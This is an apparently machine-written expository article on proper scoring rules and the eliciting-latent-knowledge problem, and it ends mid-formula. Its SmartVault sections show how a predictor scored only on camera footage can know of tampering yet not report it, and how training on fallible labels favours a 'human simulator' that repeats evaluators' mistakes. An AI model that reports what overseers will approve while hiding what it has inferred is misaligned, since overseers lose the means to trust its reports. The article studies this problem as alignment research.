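# Why proper scoring of observable predictions fails to elicit a model's latent knowledge

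## What does a proper scoring rule reward?

A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. Meteorologists adopted the idea to keep weather forecasters honest, and statisticians and economists later developed a general theory of it. The usual loss function for training a language model is also a proper scoring rule, with its sign reversed.

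Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A model that learns to predict what people will see may, in the process, work out things they cannot see, and researchers would like the model to report those things. Proper scoring is a natural tool to try because it already gets a forecaster to state its true probabilities, but how far it helps depends on what the score rewards.

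### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who knows the scoring formula can study the formula instead of the weather and write down whatever number scores best. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and looked for a score that would give a meteorologist no reason to do it. His answer was the squared error. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, subtract the outcome *y* from the reported probability *r*, and square the difference. The loss is (*r* − *y*)², so lower is better. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles every figure. The numbers below are half of his.)

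The general definition comes from Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A scoring rule is a function *S*(*P*, *x*) that takes a forecast *P* and the event *x* that then happens, and returns a reward. Suppose the forecaster's real belief is the distribution *Q*. Write *S*(*P*, *Q*) for the reward she expects, given that belief, if she announces *P*. The rule is proper if

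*S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≥ *S*(*P*, *Q*) for all *P* and *Q*,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *P* = *Q*. The word "strictly" matters. A rule that pays one point whenever the outcome ranked likeliest by the forecaster comes about is proper, since honesty never costs anything. But someone who believes in a 30% chance of rain does equally well by announcing 1%. Under a strictly proper rule the honest forecast is the only best one.

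For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let *p* be the forecaster's true probability of rain and *r* her report. Her expected loss is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p* − 2*pr* + *r*²
= *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

Nothing she writes down changes the first term. The second is zero if she reports *r* = *p* and positive otherwise.

Brier's illustration used ten occasions, with rain on three of them. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart and says 0.3 every time has an average loss of 0.21. If she says 0.2 every time, the loss is 0.22, which is 0.21 plus the square of her error of 0.1. If she says 0 every time, the loss is 0.30. The plain distance between *r* and *y*, which looks just as reasonable as a score, would reward her for sounding certain. With *p* = 0.3, the expected distance is 0.3 + 0.4*r*, which is 0.42 for the honest report of 0.3 and only 0.30 for a report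 of 0.

The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, which is log *r* if the event happens and log(1 − *r*) if it does not. In the rain example, using natural logarithms, the honest report of 0.3 scores −0.611 on average and a report of 0.2 scores −0.639, so the honest report again scores higher. The two rules differ most in how they treat misplaced certainty. Under the Brier score, the loss on a single event is at most 1, whereas a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that the logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models. Such a model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the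 probability it gave to the piece that followed.

There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules, and Gneiting and Raftery's central theorem shows how to construct them. Let *G*(*P*) be the score that an honest forecaster with belief *P* expects. A rule is proper exactly when *G* is convex (bowl-shaped) and the scores for announcing *P* define a tangent to *G* at *P*. The tangents to −*p*(1 − *p*) give the Brier score with a minus sign, and the tangents to *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) give the logarithmic score.

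Convexity also means that a forecaster who learns more before she reports can expect her score to rise or stay the same, because the average of a convex function over her possible later beliefs is at least its value at her present one. The term *p*(1 − *p*) in the Brier score reflects this, since it is largest at *p* = 0.5 and vanishes when she is sure. The actual forecasts in Brier's table, made by someone who could partly tell wet occasions from dry ones, had an average loss of about 0.095, less than half that of the best constant forecast. So a proper rule rewards both candour about one's probabilities and any work that makes those probabilities better informed about the scored event. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010) were interested in the second in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*. They wanted to shape *G* so that an expert would find a report worth producing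 only when its value to the buyer exceeded the expert's cost of producing it.

Adjusting a proper score can also easily make it improper. Atmospheric scientists often express a forecaster's score as a fraction of the possible improvement over a reference forecast, such as the long-run average for the date, to compare forecasts across places where the weather is easier or harder to predict. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. If the underlying score is the Brier score, the gain from hedging shrinks towards zero as the number of independent forecasts grows, but for any finite number, honest forecasting is only approximately optimal.

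### What the guarantee assumes

Computing the score *S*(*P*, *x*) requires knowing the outcome *x*. Brier could fill in his table because the Weather Bureau knew when it had rained. Propriety therefore applies only to forecasts of outcomes that someone checks.

It also assumes that the forecaster maximises the expected score. A meteorologist who cares only about winning a contest may do better with a bold forecast she does not believe, because second place is worth nothing to her. Fang and colleagues treat the case of an expert for whom each extra dollar is not worth the same, for instance because she dislikes risk. If her utility function is known and invertible, the buyer can restore the incentive by applying the function's inverse to the payments. The assumption is in some ways easier to state for a machine-learning model, because training adjusts the model's parameters directly to improve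 its average score on recorded cases, without needing a payment as an incentive. Gneiting and Raftery describe the statistical version, which chooses the parameters with the best mean score on a sample. Under suitable conditions, these approach the true parameters as the sample grows. Maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting a statistical model, is this procedure with the logarithmic score. Training a large network only approximates it, so "the model maximises expected score" is an idealisation, though a useful one for asking what training pushes towards.

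The last assumption is that the forecast does not change the outcome. This fails if, say, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in such settings the report with the highest expected score generally does not match what the forecaster believes will happen once it has made that report.

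### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, gave this alignment problem its name and its standard example. In its example, a diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to protect the diamond, so an AI system operates it.

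The core of that system is a predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People look at these forecasts and judge whether the result looks good. A second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage the second model rates highly. Some of these plans are far too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner can only judge them by the footage.

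The predictor is trained with the kind of scoring described above. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues give a concrete version of the story in which the predictor is trained to raise a lower bound on the log-probability of the later video, given the earlier video and the actions. This is a practical approximation of the logarithmic score, with the later video as the outcome *x*.

Suppose the search finds a plan in which the diamond leaves the building but the camera still shows a diamond. Perhaps a convincing fake sits on the pedestal, or someone has interfered with the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond on a pedestal. The owner looks at the forecast and approves the plan.

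The *evaluator* is the person or mechanism that scores the answers. An *observation* is anything the score can depend on, such as the camera footage in this example, a resolved event, or a label from an evaluator. A *hidden fact*, which the technical literature calls a latent variable, is something about the world that the evaluator does not observe, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. *Latent knowledge* is what a model has worked out about hidden facts, whether or not the model reports it.

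Hidden facts can be ordinary. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so a good model can make a decent guess at it. The developers have no record to check that guess against, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone.

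Whether a fact is hidden depends on the observer and the time. As Friedl and colleagues recount, astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed hidden until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. In eliciting latent knowledge, the relevant observer is the evaluator questioning the model. A fact may be hidden from the evaluator because the model has sensors the evaluator lacks, or because the model interprets the same data better. For example, a drone may stream its laser scans to a human operator who can't interpret them.

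The claim that the predictor "knows" about the tampering is fairly modest. Christiano and colleagues argue that once the camera has stopped showing what happens in the room, a predictor could not accurately forecast what will appear on the screen without accounting for the tampering. They illustrate this with a predictor that uses a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by probabilistic dependencies. It fixes the early footage and the planned actions, computes the probability of every combination of the remaining variables, and reads off the later footage. If it predicts a diamond on the screen because a robber will doctor the camera, the doctoring must be represented somewhere among those variables.

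A correct forecast doesn't always show that the predictor has registered the tampering. It might forecast a diamond out of something like habit, because nearly all the footage in its training data showed one. But if a predictor forecasts an empty pedestal after an ordinary theft and a diamond after a theft with a doctored camera, something in its computation must differ between the two cases. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge, but their informal criteria rule out forecasts made from habit. Some feature of the model's computation should be robustly correlated with the hidden fact, and that correlation should be part of the reason the model's loss is low. The question should also be plainly about something in the outside world, and the model should understand how people use the relevant words. "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" easily qualifies as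 such a question. The owner would like to ask the predictor this, but it would need an additional part, a reporter, to answer.

### Honesty and truthfulness

The owner might want a truthful answer or an honest one, and these are different. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it believes what it says. If the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone and the system answers "yes, it is still there", the answer is dishonest, and would be even if the thief had returned the diamond without the predictor knowing. If a good fake has fooled the predictor, "yes" is honest but false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for lying in language models, relies on the same distinction, since a model can get its facts wrong without intending to mislead anyone.

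When statisticians say that proper scoring encourages honesty, they mean that it encourages forecasts that match the forecaster's beliefs. A forecast of 0.3 for rain is honest if 0.3 is the forecaster's probability, whether or not it rains. Friedl and colleagues define honesty for answers that name a single value rather than a probability. Such an answer is honest if it gives the most probable value according to the model's own picture of the world, given its observations.

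Checking truthfulness requires evidence about the world, while checking honesty requires evidence about the model's beliefs, which is harder to get from a neural network. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a public standard for AI partly for this reason. They also feared that a system rewarded for stating a falsehood, and tested only for honesty, would have an incentive to come to believe it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. The SmartVault example is designed to avoid most of this difficulty. The diamond is either on the pedestal or not, and in the cases that Christiano and colleagues care about, the predictor's success would be very hard to explain if it had not registered whether the diamond was there.

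## Why can a perfect forecast leave a hidden fact unreported?

Training scores the SmartVault's predictor on camera footage, so its score depends on the report it gives and on what the camera then shows. Write *r* for the report, *O* for the observation and *L* for the hidden fact. In the simplest version, *O* is 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it shows an empty pedestal, while *L* is 1 if the diamond is really there and 0 if it is gone. Whatever the scoring rule *S*, the forecaster's expected score for the report *r* is

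*P*(*O* = 1) · *S*(*r*, 1) + *P*(*O* = 0) · *S*(*r*, 0).

This sum does not include the probability of *L*. Two forecasters who agree about the camera therefore expect the same score for any given report, even if they disagree about the diamond.

### Two beliefs with the same forecast

Here are two such forecasters' beliefs, written as the probability of each combination.

| | Belief A | Belief B |
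|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera shows it (*L* = 1, *O* = 1) | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Diamond gone, camera shows one (*L* = 0, *O* = 1) | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Diamond there, camera shows none (*L* = 1, *O* = 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Diamond gone, camera shows none (*L* = 0, *O* = 0) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Chance that the camera shows a diamond | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance that the diamond is there | 0.89 | 0.06 |

Forecaster A thinks the camera is fairly reliable and the diamond is probably safe. Forecaster B thinks a thief has probably taken the diamond and left a good fake. Both give a 0.90 probability that the camera will show a diamond, so both expect a Brier loss of 0.09. If the camera shows a diamond, they still disagree about whether it is real. A's probability that it is real rises to 0.98, while B's stays at about 0.06.

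The owner could also ask for the probability that the diamond is there and score the answer by a formula based on the footage, but no such formula can make honesty strictly best under both beliefs. If it did, answering 0.89 would have a higher expected score than answering 0.06 under belief A. The two beliefs give the footage the same probabilities, so 0.89 would also have the higher expected score under belief B, where 0.06 is the honest answer. A formula that ignores the extra answer gives every answer the same score. Any other formula favours some answers over others because of what the camera is likely to show. With the Brier score applied to the footage, for example, the best answer is 0.90 under both beliefs.

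Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the distribution of what they observe does not determine the quantity they want. A probability table for two yes-or-no facts has three free numbers, and a forecast of *O* fixes only one of them. The other two are the chance that the diamond is there if the camera shows it and the chance that it is there if the camera doesn't. Both can take any value, so a forecast of 0.90 is compatible with any probability that the diamond is there.

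Weather forecasting has a mild version of the same problem, because instruments have errors. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) separates the unobserved truth from the recorded data that forecasters use for verification, and defines propriety in terms of the recorded data. A forecaster who knows that a rain gauge reads low scores best by forecasting the low reading.

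### Knowing and disclosing

The predictor still gains by working out where the diamond is, because knowing *L* improves its forecasts of *O*. Suppose that a predictor with belief A could find out *L* before making its forecast. It would assign a probability of 0.99 to a diamond appearing on camera if the diamond was there and 0.18 if it was gone, and its expected loss would fall from 0.09 to about 0.026. That loss would be the same whether or not the predictor told anyone about the diamond, so the score does not reward disclosing *L*.

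Some hidden facts also improve the forecast more than others. Under belief B, finding out *L* would lower the expected loss only from 0.0900 to 0.0897, because the camera will probably show a diamond either way. Finding out whether the fake is good enough to fool the camera would help more. Training pushes a predictor to work out hidden facts only to the extent that they affect what it has to forecast, so it gains nothing from working out a fact that leaves no trace in the footage. The SmartVault argument therefore relies on tampering, which changes the footage a great deal.

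### Scoring against an evaluator's label

Suppose the owner asks the model directly whether the diamond is there. A person watches the footage and labels the case "present" or "absent", and training scores the model's answer against that label with the Brier score. The label is another observation, so this does not score *L*.

Say the model gives the diamond a 0.02 chance of being there, and also gives the label "present" a 0.97 chance, because the footage is convincing. Its expected losses are

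reporting 0.97: 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029
reporting 0.02: 0.029 + (0.97 − 0.02)² = 0.932.

The honest answer about the diamond has about 32 times the expected loss of answering 0.97. The logarithmic score also favours 0.97, with an expected loss of 0.13 against 3.80 for the honest answer. Every strictly proper rule favours 0.97 here, because that is the probability the model actually assigns to the event that determines its score.

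If the evaluator could see the truth, the model would have an incentive to report it honestly. Friedl and colleagues use the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen. An infallible video review checks his decisions after the match, so his best policy is to give the call he thinks most likely to be right. Rewarding correct calls therefore gives him a reason to be honest, even when the linesmen have misled him.

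The damage a fallible evaluator does depends on whether the model can predict the mistakes. Friedl and colleagues draw the same distinction. Suppose an evaluator can see the truth but presses the wrong button at random 10% of the time. A model that assigns probability 0.02 to the diamond being there should assign probability 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116 to the label "present". If it has to give a one-word answer, its best answer is still "absent", which is honest. Its best probability report rises from 0.02 to 0.116, but the shift is regular, so the owner could correct for it.

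An evaluator might be right except when someone has doctored the camera, and a model might be able to tell when this has happened. In those cases the model would be almost certain that the label will be "present", so "present" would be its highest-scoring answer even though it believes the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues observe that when the labels contain mistakes like these, training favours a reporter that reproduces them. They call such a reporter a human simulator.

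### When a forecast reveals the belief

Some forecasts of observations do reveal what the forecaster thinks about a hidden fact. Let *K* be a table that gives the probability of each observation for each possible state of the hidden fact. The forecast is then

*P*(*O*) = *K P*(*L*).

The owner can work backwards from the forecast of *O* to the forecaster's belief about *L* if the owner knows *K* and *K* is invertible, meaning that different beliefs about *L* always lead to different forecasts of *O*. The forecaster must also believe that the same *K* is correct, because it bases its forecast on its own view of the sensor.

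For a yes-or-no fact, *K* comes down to two error rates. Let *α* be the chance that the sensor shows a diamond when there is one, and *β* the chance that it shows none when there is none. If *p* is the forecaster's probability for the diamond and *q* its forecast that the sensor will show one, then

*q* = *αp* + (1 − *β*)(1 − *p*), and so *p* = (*q* + *β* − 1) / (*α* + *β* − 1).

If a sensor has *α* = 0.95 and *β* = 0.90, a forecaster who gives the diamond a 0.89 chance of being in the vault will forecast 0.8565, and one who gives it a 0.06 chance will forecast 0.151. Putting these forecasts into the second formula returns 0.89 and 0.06 exactly. A strictly proper score on the sensor reading therefore also elicits the belief about the diamond, without anyone opening the vault.

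Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, 12 of whom (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had estimated the test's *α* as 0.941 and its *β* as 0.969. These values lower the estimated share with HIV to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, partly because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV and so measured *β* imprecisely.

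The formula fails if *α* + *β* = 1, because the sensor is then as likely to show a diamond when the diamond is gone as when it is there, so its reading carries no information. When the sum is close to 1, the formula still gives an answer but magnifies every error. With *α* = 0.55 and *β* = 0.50, a forecast that is off by 0.01 shifts the inferred belief by 0.2.

van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, give the condition for any finite number of states. They call a corruption process "reconstructible" if some linear map undoes its effect on probabilities, and they show that most ordinary kinds of label noise qualify. The same inverse can go into the score itself, as in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), which adjusts a model's training loss for known rates of mislabelling.

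This method can't tell beliefs A and B apart because they differ on *K*. Under belief A, the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.99 if there is one and 0.18 if there isn't. Under belief B, those probabilities are 0.83 and 0.90. If either forecaster reports 0.90, an owner who trusts the camera as much as the first forecaster does will infer that the diamond is there with probability 0.89. The second forecaster, who holds belief B, actually puts that probability at 0.06. Had it shared the first forecaster's view of the camera, it would have forecast 0.23, and the owner would have known that something was wrong.

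### How tampering destroys the link

A thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens changes *K*. The camera may now show a diamond with probability 0.97 whether or not one is there. Then *α* + *β* − 1 is zero, the forecast *q* is 0.97 for every belief *p*, and nobody can infer *p* from *q*.

The owner could measure the camera's error rates beforehand by running it with and without the diamond in place, but those rates would describe the camera under test conditions. Edwards and colleagues require error rates that are "transportable", meaning they carry over from the validation study to the population of interest, and they suggest that the lack of suitable rates may be the largest barrier to using the estimator. In the SmartVault, the rates can differ for every plan, and the search makes this worse by choosing plans for their predicted footage. A plan can make the camera more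 likely to show the diamond either by protecting the diamond or by making the camera show it whether or not it is there, and a search based only on the footage treats these as equally good.

If tampering is possible but not certain, the forecast still carries some information about the diamond. Suppose the photograph has an even chance of being over the lens, whether or not the diamond is there, and an untouched camera has the same error rates as the sensor above. The camera then shows a diamond with probability 0.96 if there is one and 0.535 if there isn't. This *K* is invertible, so the owner could still recover the forecaster's belief about the diamond. To do so, however, the owner would need to know the forecaster's probability of tampering, which is also a belief about a hidden fact.

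### Other rules, more data, better calibration

Changing the scoring rule does not help, because the Brier score, the logarithmic score and every other rule based on *O* give the two forecasters the same expected score for the same report. Increasing the reward multiplies both expected scores by the same factor, so they remain equal.

More footage of the same kind does not help either. Suppose the vault runs *n* times independently and the camera shows a diamond *k* times. That record has probability 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ under both belief A and belief B, so even a million runs provide no evidence for one over the other. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove more generally that if two possible states of the world produce the same observations but call for different actions, no learning method can guarantee a good result in both.

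Someone who knows that either A or B describes the vault correctly, but not which, does best in the worst case by giving the diamond a probability of 0.475, halfway between 0.89 and 0.06. If someone eventually opened the vault and scored that answer, its expected Brier loss would be 0.172 higher than that of the correct probability, no matter how much footage there had been. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a similar problem with human approval. If the diamond is safe in a million training cases and people approve every time, the training cases still don't show whether "good" means that the diamond is safe or that people think it is.

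Adding a different kind of sensor can help. Scales under the pedestal would separate A from B if the fake had the wrong weight. But *O* is then a pair of readings, and the same argument applies to any plan that makes both the camera and the scales read as if the diamond were there. Christiano and colleagues favour installing many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because the approach might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They also think it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is guarding it.

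Better calibration would not necessarily reveal the hidden fact. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a probability of 0.90 happen 90% of the time. Here the event is a diamond appearing on camera, and two forecasters with beliefs A and B could both be perfectly calibrated about that. To check their calibration about the diamond itself, the owner would have to know how often it was there.

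### Text as the observation

In the first stage of a language model's training, the observation is text, and the logarithmic score applies to the model's forecast of each next token (a word or part of a word). *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that the average loss per token multiplied by the document's length equals the expected negative log-probability of the full text. This equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over texts is from the real one, plus a constant that the model cannot change. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each text the probability with which it occurs.

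Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that no term in this objective refers to the world. Training pushes the model towards calibrated probabilities for which token comes next, not for whether an assertion is true. A false statement that people often write should therefore get a high probability. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a weak model that says a broken mirror is broken, and a more advanced one that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. If asked whether that was true, the advanced model might well call it a superstition, though the author had not tried this. Both of its answers could be excellent forecasts of how such texts continue.

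In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) use a survey of American adults to imagine a model that answers questions about the shape of the Earth as the public would. It says "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. If the training text had those proportions, matching them would give an expected logarithmic loss of 0.64. Cutting the probability of "flat" to one in a billion and adding the difference to "round" would raise the loss to 2.39. The loss would rise even though the new probabilities describe the Earth far better, because they are a much worse forecast of what people write.

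Here, the process that turns events into text plays the role of the table *K*. Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to explain when the frequencies in text match the probabilities of events. If writers see each toss and report it faithfully, the share of texts that say "heads" equals the share of tosses that land heads. If they have to guess unseen tosses, the shares match only if their beliefs are right and they guess heads exactly as often as they expect it. But a writer who wants to be right as often as possible will guess heads every time, whether the coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time. The text would be identical for both coins, so even a perfect model of it could not distinguish them.

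Reporting is also unfaithful in more ordinary ways. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention a banana's colour when it is yellow. Correcting for such habits would require knowing how each kind of fact comes to be written down, which varies by topic, author and period.

A model can also predict text better by inferring what a document is about and, more generally, what unseen causes shaped it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) formalises this idea by treating text as the product of hidden concepts. Assuming enough data, a flexible enough model and successful optimisation, it derives a link between a next-token predictor's internal representations and the probabilities of those concepts given the text so far. The result suggests that the model may contain information about the concepts, but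 training still scores only its next-token predictions.

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability in its answer, instead of inferring one from the probabilities it gives to words. This avoids confusing how often a model outputs a word with how likely it rates the event, since a model that outputs "heads" every time can still state a 60% chance of heads. They acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but see this as a limitation of current models that further training can reduce. That seems right for events that somebody later checks. For a hidden fact, training still needs something to compare the stated probability with, and using a label from a person who has only seen the footage raises the choice between 0.97 and 0.02 again.

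In much of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training raises the predicted rating. When a program can check an answer, as with a sum, its correctness is observable and training can reward it directly. But when the rating depends on a person's judgement, two answers that look equally good to that person get the same reward, even if the model has computed that one of them is false.

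## Which quantities can a scoring rule extract?

So far, the forecaster has reported a probability for every possible observation. People often want a single number instead, such as a sales figure or a temperature. Scoring rules cannot elicit some of these numbers, even when everyone sees the outcome. Statisticians and economists have worked out which ones, and their theory shows how this problem differs from the problem of hidden facts.

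In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value. A "statistician" knew how the simulation generated the values and reported the true mean for each day. An "optimist" said 5 every day, and a "pessimist" said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96, slightly below the statistician's 0.97. The optimist had the lowest average error when Gneiting measured it as a share of the forecast.

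The statistician lost because she reported means under scores for which the mean is not the best report. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and in this simulation it is only 0.455 times the mean. A forecaster with her knowledge who reported medians would have scored 0.86.

### Scores as tangent lines

Gneiting and Raftery's theorem, that proper scores are tangents to a convex curve, is easiest to picture for a yes-or-no event. A forecaster who announces probability *r* gets *S*(*r*, 1) if the event happens and *S*(*r*, 0) if it doesn't. Her expected score, plotted against her belief *p*, is therefore a straight line from *S*(*r*, 0) at *p* = 0 to *S*(*r*, 1) at *p* = 1.

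Each possible announcement has its own line, so the scoring rule is a menu of lines from which the forecaster chooses. *Dual Scoring* (Chambers, Healy and Lambert) describes proper scoring rules in much the same way, as menus of payoffs. Her best choice is the line that is highest at her actual belief. The height of the highest line at each belief *p* defines a curve *V*(*p*), which is convex because it is the maximum of straight lines. Under a proper rule, the line for announcing *r* touches the curve at *p* = *r* and never rises above it, so it is a tangent.

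For the Brier score, negated so that higher is better, the curve is −*p*(1 − *p*). The line for announcing 0.3 runs from −0.09 at *p* = 0 to −0.49 at *p* = 1 and touches the curve at *p* = 0.3, where both equal −0.21. At *p* = 0.5 the line is at −0.29 and the curve is at −0.25, so a forecaster who believes 0.5 loses 0.04 on average by announcing 0.3.

The construction also works in reverse. Draw any smooth convex curve *V*, take its tangent at *r*, and read off the tangent's height at the two ends:

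*S*(*r*, 1) = *V*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*V*′(*r*)
*S*(*r*, 0) = *V*(*r*) − *rV*′(*r*).

These scores are proper because a convex curve never falls below its tangents. They are strictly proper if the curve has no straight segments. Fang and colleagues prove the general result for any finite number of outcomes, using tangent planes in place of tangent lines, and credit it to McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971).

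Where the curve is straight, a single line touches it at many beliefs, and forecasters with any of those beliefs make the same choice. This is why the rule that gives one point when the outcome ranked most likely occurs is proper but not strictly proper. Its curve, the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, has two straight pieces that meet at 0.5, so the forecaster's choice reveals only whether her belief is above or below 0.5.

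### Properties and level sets

*Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) defines a *property* as a function that assigns a value, such as the mean or median, to each probability distribution over the outcome. A loss elicits a property if, for every distribution under consideration, the property's value is the one report with the lowest expected loss. A property is *elicitable* if some loss elicits it. Gneiting traces the general idea to unpublished work by Osband in 1985 and the word "elicitable" to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham in 2008.

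Osband also showed that a property is elicitable only if its *level sets* are convex. A level set is the set of all distributions for which the property has a given value, so convexity means that a mixture of two distributions with the same value also has that value.

To prove this, suppose that a loss *S* elicits the property and that the distributions *F* and *G* both have the value *t*. Now toss a coin that the forecaster doesn't see, and draw the outcome from *F* with probability 1 − *λ* and from *G* with probability *λ*. Her expected loss for any report *x* is

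(1 − *λ*) · E_F[*S*(*x*, *Y*)] + *λ* · E_G[*S*(*x*, *Y*)].

Any report other than *t* makes both terms larger, so *t* is the only best report for the mixture. Since the loss elicits the property, the property's value for the mixture must be *t*.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) reaches the same result using tangents. The beliefs that share a best report are the points where a single tangent touches a convex surface, and those points always form a convex set.

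### Means and quantiles

The mean passes the test, since mixing two distributions with a mean of 5 gives another with a mean of 5. Squared error elicits the mean. If the forecaster's distribution has mean *μ*, her expected loss for reporting *x* is the variance plus (*x* − *μ*)². Her report affects only the second term, which is smallest when *x* = *μ*.

Savage found the other losses that work for the mean. Under mild smoothness conditions, as Gneiting sets out, they are exactly those of the form

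*φ*(*y*) − *φ*(*x*) − *φ*′(*x*)(*y* − *x*)

with *φ* convex. This is the height of the curve *φ* above its tangent at *x*, measured at the outcome *y*. Choosing *φ*(*x*) = *x*² gives squared error. The probability of a yes-or-no event is also a mean, namely that of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the scores for event probabilities belong to the same family.

Quantiles also pass this test. The 90% quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with probability 0.9, and if that value is 10 for two distributions, it is 10 for any mixture of them. The usual loss is 0.1 for each unit by which the report is too high and 0.9 for each unit by which it is too low. Raising the report slightly increases the expected loss in proportion to 0.1 times the chance that the outcome is below the report, and reduces it in proportion to 0.9 times the chance that the outcome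 is above. These effects balance when the outcome has a 0.9 chance of being below the report, so reporting the 90% quantile minimizes the expected loss. For the median, the two weights are equal, so the loss is absolute error up to a constant factor.

### Variance and expected shortfall

No loss elicits variance. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has a variance of zero, and so does an outcome that is certain to be 10. A fair coin toss between 0 and 10 has a variance of 25, but any loss that makes "zero" the best report for both certain outcomes also makes it the best report for the coin toss.

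It is easy to get variance by asking for two numbers, however. Variance is the mean of *Y*² minus the square of the mean of *Y*, and squared error elicits both means. In the coin toss, the honest reports are 5 for *Y* and 50 for *Y*², and 50 − 25 gives the variance. The forecaster could also report the mean *m* and the variance *v* directly, with the loss

(*m* − *y*)² + (*v* + *m*² − *y*²)².

This is the same loss with the second report rewritten. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) uses Osband's principle to convert between the two pairs in this way.

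Variance also becomes elicitable by itself if everyone already knows the mean. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) points out that among distributions with the same mean, variance is the mean of *Y*² minus a constant. A second independent outcome from the same distribution can replace knowledge of the mean. Half the squared difference between the two outcomes has an expected value equal to the variance, so the forecaster can treat variance as an ordinary mean. Frongillo and Kash note that this requires more data, since the loss depends on two draws.

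Expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk, isn't elicitable either, for the same reason as variance. At the 90% level, it is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. Suppose one investment is certain to lose 10, and another loses 20 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected shortfall of 10, because the second investment loses 20 in half of its worst 10% of cases and nothing in the other half. If a coin toss decides which investment someone holds, the worst 10% consists of a 0.025 chance of losing 20 and a 0.075 chance of losing 10. The expected shortfall is then 12.5, even though it is 10 for each investment separately.

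*Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) showed that, under mild conditions, expected shortfall is elicitable jointly with the corresponding quantile, which bankers call Value at Risk. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains what expected shortfall and variance have in common. Variance is the lowest expected squared error of any point forecast, and the mean achieves it. Similarly, expected shortfall at the 90% level is the lowest expected value of *a* + 10 × (the amount by which the loss exceeds *a*) over all choices of *a*, and the 90% quantile achieves it.

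Frongillo and Kash give a recipe for any quantity of this sort. Let ℓ(*a*, *y*) be the loss in the simpler task, and ask the forecaster for her answer *a* and for a forecast *r* of the loss she expects from it. Choose a function *H* that rises but bends downwards, with slope *h*, and charge her

*H*(*r*) + *h*(*r*)(ℓ(*a*, *y*) − *r*).

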